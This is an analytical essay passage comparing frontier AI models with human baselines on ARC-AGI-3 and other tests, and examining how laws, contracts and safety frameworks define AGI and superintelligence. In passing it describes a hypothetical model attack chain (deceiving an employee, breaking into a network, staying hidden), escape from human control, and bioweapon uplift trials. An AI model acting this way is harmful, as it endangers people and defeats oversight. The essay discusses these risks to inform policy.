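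Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first counts for 1/15 of the score and the last for 5/15. A game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels the model finished, so a model that fails only the last of five levels gets at most 10/15, or about 67 per cent. The final result is the average over all games.

The same total can therefore describe very different players. One model might score 63 per cent by finishing every level with about 26 per cent more actions than the baseline. Another might match the baseline wherever it succeeds but get stuck in many games. Even a perfect score doesn't require a lead on every level. By the formula, a model that is well ahead on the first four of five levels could take about 1.7 times as many actions as the baseline on the last and still get 100 per cent. (The paper's text describes a slightly stricter cap than its formula,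 which would reduce this to about 1.2 times.)

The foundation says that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games. This means some people finished each game, not that a typical person would score 100 per cent. If six of ten testers finish a five-level game and the other four get stuck after level 3, the six can score at most 100 per cent and the four at most 40, so the average is at most 76. The baseline is also stricter than "the median tester", because it leaves out everyone who didn't complete the level.

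### Why Astra has two scores

A *harness* is the software that shows a model the state of the game and sends the model's moves back to the game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results from two harnesses on the 55 "semi-private" games, which the foundation keeps unpublished. The foundation ran each harness at six settings for how much the model reasons before it answers.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
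|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two figures at the top of ARC Prize's announcement, 62.7 and 99.9 per cent, are the best in each column. The harness affects the score far more than the effort setting does. Astra with no reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter beats Astra at maximum effort in the Standard harness by 34 points, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

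The harnesses differ in what Astra retains between moves. In the Standard harness, it keeps only the notes it writes down and loses its private reasoning after each move. The Provider Adapter keeps that reasoning and condenses the conversation when it gets long (*compaction*). Memory may also explain the odd result at the bottom of the Standard column, where low reasoning effort does worse than none. With reasoning switched off, a model may do more of its thinking in the visible reply, which the harness preserves.

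OpenAI had argued for these features five weeks before the launch in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). It describes a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. With both features on, an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved all six.

ARC Prize reports both results because they measure different things. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with only that interface. The Provider Adapter measures how well a model does with the memory features its maker designed for it.

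ARC Prize had good reason to distrust custom harnesses. In one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0 per cent without a custom harness and 97.1 per cent with one from Duke University, but in another it scored 0 either way. Researchers had developed that harness on a few of the public games, so part of the 97.1 per cent probably came from their insight. This objection is weaker against the Provider Adapter, because the two settings are general features of OpenAI's service. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, they do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3.

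The Provider Adapter seems the fairer of the two harnesses for comparing Astra with people. A person remembers why they pressed a key a minute ago, while Astra in the Standard harness is more like someone with amnesia who relies on a notebook. The human testers had no notebook, though, so neither harness matches their situation exactly. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a third harness, where it could write and run its own code. For a maze game with guards, it wrote programs to find routes, handle combat and predict patrols. ARC Prize treats this as a result for the model and its tools together, because the human testers had no such tools.

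Mixing the harnesses makes Astra's progress look larger than it was. In a widely shared comparison, Astra's 99.9 per cent came from the Provider Adapter and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent from the Standard harness, according to TNW, which admits that its own launch coverage made the same mistake. OpenAI's results table also puts the two scores in one row, with a footnote about Astra's harness. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 per cent and Sol 7.8, which is still a very large improvement.

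### How far ahead of people Astra is

The score gives no credit for efficiency beyond 1.15 times the baseline, so action counts are a better guide to how far ahead a model is. In the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96.0 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines learned to finish the games, but it now says that Astra has surpassed human parity on this measure.

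Astra leads the human baseline on almost every level of ARC-AGI-3, but it doesn't quite dominate it, since it had no lead on 4 per cent of levels. The baseline also reflects only a mid-ranking player among those who succeeded. The best first attempt at each level, which the foundation also recorded, would be a harder standard to beat.

Astra cost far more per game than the human testers did. Its best run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games. ARC Prize paid its testers roughly $13 for each game they tried, plus $5 for each one they finished. It notes that most of this fee pays for people's time, and that the energy a brain uses on one game would cost less than a tenth of a cent as electricity. Cost is a relevant metric for an employer, but hardly for someone asking whether a machine can learn unfamiliar rules.

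### Is Astra AGI?

A model *saturates* a test when it scores so close to full marks that the test can no longer distinguish it from a better one. OpenAI says that Astra saturates ARC-AGI-3. This is true only of the Provider Adapter result, not the Standard one. Franzen (2026) reports in *'Welcome to the AGI era'* that OpenAI also said at the launch that Astra likely marks the onset of AGI, and that the company's president, Greg Brockman, ended a press briefing by welcoming reporters to "the AGI era".

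ARC Prize calls the result a major milestone but writes, "we are not claiming that it is AGI." It explains that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and do not represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that saturating the test would not prove AGI. Its original standard for beating the test was an average over all the private games, but Astra's published scores come from the semi-private half and do not include another 55 games that the foundation guards more closely.

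OpenAI and ARC Prize mean different things by AGI. OpenAI's charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". ARC Prize requires a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. ARC Prize's definition is stricter in one way, since a machine could do most paid work and still be unable to learn something that people pick up easily. Both definitions are clear enough to test, but success at puzzle games doesn't show that a system meets either one. Testing OpenAI's definition requires comparing a system's work with that of people doing the same jobs.

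### Other results, with and without people

OpenAI published dozens of other scores for Astra without human scores for comparison. In this table, "missing" means that OpenAI published a result without a human baseline.

| Task | GPT-6 Astra | People |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1, puzzles with coloured grids | 98.5% | 64.2% on average |
| Smallest proven limit on prime gaps (lower is better) | 186, with Astra's help | 240 |
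| FrontierMath Tier 4, very hard mathematics | 97.6% | Missing |
| OSWorld 2.0, computer use, partial credit | 72.6% | Missing |
| Agents' Last Exam, professional assignments | 59.3% | Missing |
| Humanity's Last Exam, expert questions, with tools | 57.2% | Missing |

On ARC-AGI-1, Astra scored about 1.5 standard deviations above the human average that Morris and colleagues used for their jaggedness index. The people and the model may not have attempted the same puzzles.

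The result on prime numbers uses the hardest baseline in the table, the best that any mathematician had achieved. Mathematicians want to prove that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within a fixed distance of each other, and to make that distance as small as possible. The smallest proven distance was 246 for more than a decade, until Julia Stadlmann recently reduced it to 240. OpenAI reports that Astra helped reduce it to 186, and has published the proof. The word "helped" means that people and a machine achieved this together, and we can't tell from the number how much each contributed.

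A percentage without a human baseline doesn't show whether a model is ahead of people or behind them. Humanity's Last Exam draws on specialist knowledge from many subjects, and hardly anyone could answer more than a small part of it alone. Astra's 57.2 per cent looks mediocre beside its mathematics results, but it might be far above any individual's score and below that of a team of specialists. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scores 65.0 per cent on the same exam, so Astra doesn't lead other models on every test.

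Astra's OSWorld score of 72.6 per cent includes partial credit. A model that completes nine steps of a ten-step task might earn 90 per cent of the marks this way, but would earn nothing if only finished tasks counted. Someone who wants an expense claim filed will probably care more about whether the task was finished. The score also comes from a subset of tasks that work without internet access, so we shouldn't compare it with a full-completion score, whether a person's or another model's.

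In computer security, the comparison with people is indirect. Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws during OpenAI's testing. A more specialized model, GPT-6 Cyber, found 81 unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Firefox's code is public and experts have reviewed it for decades, so many capable people had missed these flaws. However, no human team was given the same budget to search the code again.

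### What people still did better in late 2026

The clearest recent example of humans outperforming general AI models comes from car repair. Partly (2026), a company that sells an AI model for repair shops, published a comparison of how well general models with web access could identify a car's exact variant from its identification number. The best general model, Claude Fable 5.2, identified 20 per cent. Human experts identified about 93 per cent (232 of 250) on their first pick. Partly's own model, Interpreter 3, identified 95 per cent and passed the rest to a person.

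These figures come from Partly's press release about its own product, Interpreter 3, and nobody independent has confirmed them. If they are roughly right, general models were still far behind people at this task in November 2026, as the parody predicted. The result would also be a good example of Kelly's maxim that general machines lose to specialized ones, but the reason may have little to do with intelligence. The company trained Interpreter 3 on licensed data from manufacturers, and a general model with the same records might do much better.

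Evidence about ordinary office work also favours people. In Hong's test, GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI launched on 17 November to succeed GPT-6 Astra, was among the models that fell short of Epoch's standard for an employee.

One possible reason is reliability. According to OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5 per cent of questions correctly on all five attempts in a test of financial and other analysis (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, 2026). If all the questions were equally hard and the attempts independent, the model's accuracy on a single attempt would be about 91 per cent. At the other extreme, the model might fail the remaining questions every time, which would make its single-attempt accuracy 62.5 per cent. An employer could plan around consistent failures more easily than random ones. We don't know whether people are more reliable at these questions,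 because the article gives no human result.

The human standard is high for simple visual tasks. *VISTA* (2026) uses results from 16 adults with university degrees, who got 95.0 per cent of maze questions and 89.5 per cent of questions about connecting lines right. This averages 92.3 per cent across *VISTA*'s 39 questions, so a model would need about 36 correct answers to match them. Researchers disagree about how much vision holds models back. *ARC-AGI-3* argued that models weren't limited by their ability to see the grid, because they could solve some games through the same interface once given the right strategy. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* argues that perception, not planning, determines performance on the test. Both could be partly right, since a good strategy may tell a model what to look for.

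Astra can't do physical work unless somebody connects it to a robot. PYMNTS reports that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96 per cent success rate, but it gives no figure for workers doing the same job. The robot would be making 40 times as many mistakes as workers who succeeded 99.9 per cent of the time, but fewer than workers who succeeded 95 per cent of the time. Sorting parts is also a narrower skill than nursing or plumbing.

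Open-ended research is the hardest case to score. A mathematician who invents a useful theory has to choose what to aim at, as well as reach a target as fixed as a known conjecture. In *AI #197*, the blogger thezvi mentions an OpenAI mathematics paper that may show a model building theory, but adds that a dispute over missing citations casts doubt on this. ARC Prize says it is still working out how to evaluate open-ended innovation. Until someone does, claims that people lead in open-ended research will depend on expert judgement of individual papers.

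### Which gaps are closing

The gap on ARC-AGI-3 closed quickly. When the test came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.50 per cent. Less than six months later, Astra scored 62.7 per cent with a similarly minimal interface. With its memory features on, it beat the human baseline on most levels. The March result therefore did not prove a lasting human advantage.

Models are also improving steadily on several tests that have no human baseline, so we can see only that they are approaching full marks. On OSWorld 2.0, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7 per cent and took about 75 minutes per task in OpenAI's simulations, while GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6 per cent in about 40. On Agents' Last Exam, Sol scored 53.6 per cent and GPT-6 Astra 59.3, and IBTimes UK reports that GPT-6.2 Astra gained another 5.2 points at less than a third of its predecessor's cost. People's cost advantage is therefore probably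 shrinking too, at least for this kind of work.

No trend is known for several of the possible human strengths. The figures for car variants, the analyst questions answered correctly five times out of five, Epoch's office tasks and the Mercedes-Benz robot are each a single measurement, so they can't show whether a gap is closing. The robot and analyst-question figures don't even establish that a gap exists. For research, the nearest thing to a trend is OpenAI's own risk rating. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is OpenAI's first public model rated "high" for its ability to speed up the development of new AI. That is some evidence of progress in AI research, but the rating doesn't measure how the model compares with a human researcher.

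New models can also get worse at some things. After trying GPT-6.2 Astra, thezvi concluded that it was more intelligent but had gotten worse on "many forms of usefulness", and kept using Claude Opus 5.5 for most purposes. This is one user's opinion, and it conflicts with OpenAI's reported gains on professional tasks.

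## Policies and agreements that must say what "superintelligence" is

OpenAI and ARC Prize can disagree about whether GPT-6 Astra is AGI without financial or legal consequences. But when a law or contract uses a term like "AGI" or "superintelligence", a court or regulator may have to decide whether a particular machine fits it.

### A call for a prohibition

The Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, released the *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) on 22 October, according to Asia Times. Its signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. The definition appears in a paragraph of context, rather than in the sentence that calls for the ban, and describes AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks".

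This definition, like Bostrom's, is a slightly looser version of the "ahead on every relevant metric" reading. "Essentially all" allows a few exceptions, "significantly" requires a clear lead, and "cognitive" excludes physical work. The baseline is less clear, since "all humans" could mean each person separately or humanity working together, which would be much harder to beat.

The dangers listed in the same paragraph, which range from economic obsolescence to human extinction, depend on the effects a machine can have. A machine that could take over power grids but was poor at law, history and poetry would not meet the definition, yet it could still cause some of these harms. This mismatch does little harm in a petition, which only has to show what its signatories want. But politicians have begun to reuse the text. A draft bill on data centres from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026)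 quotes the call for a prohibition, which does not itself define superintelligence.

### "Super Intelligence" as a name for all AI

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) about the order announces a new "era". The law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that, for now, the new term has the same meaning in federal law as "artificial intelligence". According to Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. § 9401*, the law defines artificial intelligence as a machine-based system that can, for objectives people have set, make "predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments".

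A spam filter meets this definition, since it decides which messages reach an inbox. The definition makes no comparison with people, so it fits none of the four readings of "superhuman", and a program that is worse than a child at everything could still count as a Super Intelligence. Trump seems to have chosen "super" mainly for its sound. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes him as saying that "super is the best word of all and it's the simplest".

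The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a legal definition of the term, but only Congress can adopt one. Until it does, agencies will write "super intelligence" while the laws they administer still use "artificial intelligence", as Hindustan Times' *Trump's safety accord says it's 'super intelligence', not AI* reports. If Congress replaced the present definition of artificial intelligence with one that covered only machines better than people, laws that now apply to ordinary AI programs might stop applying to them.

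On the same day, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The term is in the title, but the commitments are meant for every company "training and deploying frontier models". These companies should monitor their models for dangers in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and have outsiders audit the controls. None of this requires them to decide whether a model is superintelligent. The United States and China also announced talks that month. Washington calls them a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and Beijing calls them a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", so the two governments probably have no agreed definition of superintelligence.

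The new usage makes political disagreements harder to follow. In a speech at the United Nations on 22 September, Trump promised to "only encourage superintelligence", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. The next day, two members of Congress presented a bill to ban it. Trump and the bill's sponsors do disagree about policy, but he was using the word as a new name for all AI, while they meant machines that people could no longer control.

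### Definitions in Congress

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas sponsor *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Their summary of the bill proposes up to 20 years in prison for people who violate the ban and a "corporate death penalty" for companies, which usually means that the state dissolves them. These penalties make the bill's definition of superintelligence especially important.

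Under the summary's definition, a system is superintelligent if its abilities "match or exceed" those of humans "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or if someone could easily modify it to reach that level. The leading models of 2026 may well meet this definition already. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics, reading and writing on the ten-ability test of Hendrycks and colleagues, which compares it with a well-educated adult. The proposed federal agency would have to supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, and that might then include products people use every day.

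The sponsors' press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, has a narrower version, in which the system must *exceed* human performance "across most domains". This is closer to what people usually mean by superintelligence, but "most" requires counting domains, and there is no official list. Suppose a machine outperforms people in six domains out of ten. If someone divides one of the other four into three smaller domains, the same machine leads in only six out of twelve. That is not most of them, so its makers would no longer be breaking the law. The wording also doesn't settle whether "human" performance is that of an average person or an expert.

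Under both versions, a system can also count as superintelligent if it has sufficient capabilities to disempower humanity. This alternative test is based on what a machine can bring about, so it covers a machine with serious weaknesses. But nobody can check directly whether a system meets it, and the answer depends on what the machine is connected to and who is trying to stop it.

For its temporary pause on advanced AI, the bill uses a measure that has nothing to do with human ability. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the House version generally covers systems trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers can estimate this number before training starts. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number in the network) and each *token* (a word or part of a word) in the training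 text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens therefore needs about

6 × 10¹¹ × 1.7 × 10¹³ ≈ 1.02 × 10²⁵

and falls just inside the pause. The figure is easy to check but only loosely related to danger, because better training methods get more ability out of the same computing power. The bill would let the head of the new department adjust it every year.

An earlier bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), sponsored by Senator Josh Hawley, joins its conditions with "and" instead of "or". In the text published by the U.S. Congress, a superintelligence must have "all of the characteristics" on a list, starting with the ability to work autonomously for long periods in pursuit of broad objectives. According to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, the others include matching or exceeding human cognition across most domains and being able to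 modify itself to escape human control. A dangerous system that lacked even one of them would not count as a superintelligence.

That gap matters less here than it would in the Sanders–Casar bill, where people who face prison need to know in advance what is illegal. Under Hawley's bill, developers of advanced AI would have to submit their systems for government testing whether or not anyone considered them superintelligent, and would pay at least $1 million a day if they refused. Officials would mostly use the term to know what to look out for, and a vague term is enough for that. If superintelligence seemed likely to arise, they would have to propose ways to prevent or manage it, possibly including nationalization.

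Congress has no settled vocabulary either. Another Senate bill, S. 2604, defines *AGI* as AI with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence "across most cognitive tasks". Hawley's list uses almost the same comparison for *superintelligence*. By contrast, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, writes in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025) that AGI is often seen as matching human performance at all tasks, and that superintelligence goes far beyond it. A machine could therefore exceed people in most domains, and be illegal under the Sanders–Casar bill, without being AGI as Suleyman describes it.

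None of these bills has become law. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) gives the Sanders–Casar bill little chance of passing in a Republican-controlled Congress.

### Who declares AGI under the Microsoft–OpenAI agreement

Microsoft and OpenAI faced this problem earlier because money depended on it under their contract. When Microsoft first invested in 2019, its licence covered only technology that OpenAI developed before AGI. OpenAI's board would decide when AGI had arrived, even though OpenAI, like Microsoft, had an interest in the result. The board would have used the definition in OpenAI's charter, which is about economically valuable work.

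In December 2024, The Information reported that the companies had also agreed on a financial test. OpenAI would have AGI once it had systems capable of earning its early investors the maximum profit they were entitled to, about $100 billion. Profit is easier to verify than intelligence, but it is a poor measure of it. Google's parent company made about $100 billion in 2024, largely from advertising beside search results. Kelly pointed out that nobody calls Google a superhuman AI, but a test based on profit alone would come close to classifying it as one.

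In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft changed their agreement so that a panel of independent experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel confirmed AGI. Microsoft also kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including models developed after AGI. As a result, less depended on whether OpenAI had reached AGI, but the companies did not publicly agree on a better definition of it.

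They amended the agreement again in April 2026, after seven years of trying to specify AGI or find someone to recognize it. OpenAI's payments now run until 2030, up to a maximum total, whatever progress its technology makes. OpenAI's claim that GPT-6 Astra likely marks the onset of AGI therefore no longer threatens those payments.

### Thresholds for particular dangers

AI companies have tried to avoid the same problem in their safety policies. They name a dangerous ability, decide what would show that a model has it, and commit to precautions if it does. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* describes current systems as able to beat the smartest people in some intellectual contests while remaining "spikey", or jagged. Rules that applied only to a machine ahead at everything would not cover systems that are ahead only in some areas.

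The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for cyber capability, High and Critical. A model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of all severities in many well-defended, real-world systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. A model could meet these criteria without being able to remember earlier conversations. The most direct evidence is a working exploit, which testers can run on a copy of the target. OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at Critical in September 2026, although Astra was behind Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering on Epoch's index.

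Anthropic's policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training produce known types of weapon with catastrophic potential. CB-2 covers models that could help more capable groups, with their own experts, create new weapons whose effects might far exceed those of past catastrophes.

CB-1 depends on a comparison between people with the model and people without it. Anthropic made this kind of comparison in a trial of Claude Opus 4, which it reported in 2025 under an earlier version of the policy. Participants wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25 per cent on average, and those who also had the model scored 63 per cent. A model could cross CB-1 by supplying what an untrained person lacks, even if it were below expert level at biology and very poor at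 everything else.

CB-2 is harder to test because a decisive experiment would require making the weapon. Evaluators have to rely on partial tasks and experts' opinions of how much a model would help. Even when they agree on every test result, they can disagree about whether the help is "significant".

Another of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI research itself. A model crosses it if AI causes a sustained doubling in the speed of progress, so that two years' worth takes one. Faster coding alone may not be enough. If AI speeds up a share p of the work by a factor s, and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job gets faster by a factor of

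1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

If researchers spend half their time on work that AI does ten times faster, the overall speedup factor is only 1.8. Even an infinitely fast AI would raise it to just 2, because the other half would still take as long. If the share is 60 per cent, the same tenfold improvement gives about 2.2, which is above the threshold.

A company could also double its research speed by buying more chips or hiring more people, which wouldn't count. This makes the threshold hard to check, because Anthropic has to estimate how fast research would have gone without AI and can't observe that directly. The threshold is also narrow, since a model could cross it while being useless at medicine, law or physical work.

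### Toner's case against "AGI"

Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, thinks people should mostly stop using the term "AGI". She compares the concept to a cloud. From far away it looks like a single thing, and pointing at it is good enough. Today's systems are inside the cloud, and they already meet some people's definitions of AGI but are still far from meeting others. Serious people claimed AGI had arrived in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, while others thought it was at least a decade away.

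She blames jaggedness. If every ability had improved at the same rate, machines would have met all the definitions at about the same time, and the differences between the definitions would hardly have mattered.

Toner suggests that people who expect a dramatic change should name the milestone that would cause it. Fully automated AI research could lead to an *intelligence explosion*, in which machines build better machines faster and faster. AI as adaptable as humans could cause permanent mass unemployment. AI that could supply its own energy and chips could keep running without people. If AI were conscious, that would change how we ought to treat it.

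Some of these milestones help more than others. Whether machines can keep their own power stations and chip factories running is a factual question that requires no ranking of minds. "As adaptable as humans" is another general comparison, so it needs a list of things to adapt to. There is no accepted test for consciousness.

Toner would keep the term "superintelligence", at least for AI far beyond what we have, because such AI is still far off. One reader replied that misleading definitions of the term were already appearing. The American government's use of it for spam filters supports the reader's point.

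### LeCun, Hassabis and "superhuman adaptable intelligence"

In their February 2026 paper *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Judah Goldfeder, Philippe Wyder, Yann LeCun and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv object to the word "general". They argue that humans are not general. Evolution made us good at what we needed to survive, such as walking and seeing, and we mistake this for generality because we don't notice what we can't do. They say even Magnus Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards.

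Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have replied that this argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis thinks the brain is extremely general because, with enough time, memory and data, it could learn anything computable. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people have limited time and memory, and within those limits can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

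Hassabis and LeCun can both be right. A table that assigns a random yes or no to every string of 30 zeros and ones has about a billion entries and no pattern. Reading one entry per second without sleeping, a person would need 34 years to finish it. Hassabis can say that a person with enough time and paper could master the table, and LeCun can say that no actual person will. A phone can store it in 128 megabytes, which makes the phone superhuman at this task, but hardly anyone would care. The vast number of tasks like this one is therefore weak evidence that human intelligence is narrow. Tasks people do care about, such as chess, provide better evidence.

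Goldfeder and colleagues want to replace AGI with *superhuman adaptable intelligence*, meaning AI that can learn to exceed humans at anything important we do and can also do useful things we can't. A system would not need these skills from the start, just as people have to study before they can practise medicine. Researchers should therefore measure how quickly it learns new ones.

They say a good definition must be feasible, consistent and possible to assess. They reject the definition in OpenAI's charter as impossible to assess because the list of tasks to test would keep growing. But their own definition has a similar problem, since the list of important things also grows and somebody has to decide what belongs on it. Measuring how fast a system learns still requires choosing what it should learn, because a system may learn chess in an hour but never learn nursing. Like the Sanders–Casar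 bill, the definition also leaves open which humans the system must exceed.

### What each kind of rule can miss

A narrow threshold protects people only from dangers that somebody thought to list, and those dangers can later be taken off the list. OpenAI's framework tracked persuasion as a separate category until April 2025, when the company removed it. Extraordinary skill at manipulating voters would therefore not, by itself, make a model cross any of the framework's thresholds.

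Setting a separate threshold for each ability can also miss risks that come from combining abilities. Suppose an attack requires a model to deceive an employee, break into a network and then stay hidden, and that these steps are independent. Model A has a 50 per cent chance at each step, so the whole attack works 12.5 per cent of the time. Model B has a 90 per cent chance of breaking in but only a 20 per cent chance at each of the other two steps, so its attack works 3.6 per cent of the time. A rule that flags any model with more than an 80 per cent chance at a single step would flag B but not A, although A is more than three times as likely to succeed.

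A general definition could cover A, along with dangers nobody has imagined, but a company's lawyers could find many ways to dispute its meaning. American courts can strike down a criminal law if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids, and they might reject "exceeds human cognitive performance across most domains" unless it came with an official list of domains and a stated baseline.

*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* attempts to make the general question testable. The scale scores a system from 0 to 1 on ten axes, including planning, memory and coordination, and combines the scores in a weighted geometric mean. With equal weights, a system that scored 1 on nine axes and 0.01 on memory would still get about 0.63 overall, so the scale sets a minimum on individual axes for each level. In a safety rule, though, these minimums can be a mistake, because a system that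 was dangerous in nine ways would stay at a lower level if it scored too low on memory.

Lawmakers can combine the two kinds of rule. A measurable trigger, such as 10²⁵ operations, would determine which AI systems need examination, and experts would then check those systems for both the listed dangers and anything unexpected. Hawley's bill roughly follows this approach by requiring testing first and leaving the larger judgement for later. This approach can work without a perfect definition of superintelligence, provided that both the companies and the public trust the examiners. In 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI promised an independent panel but didn't name its members.
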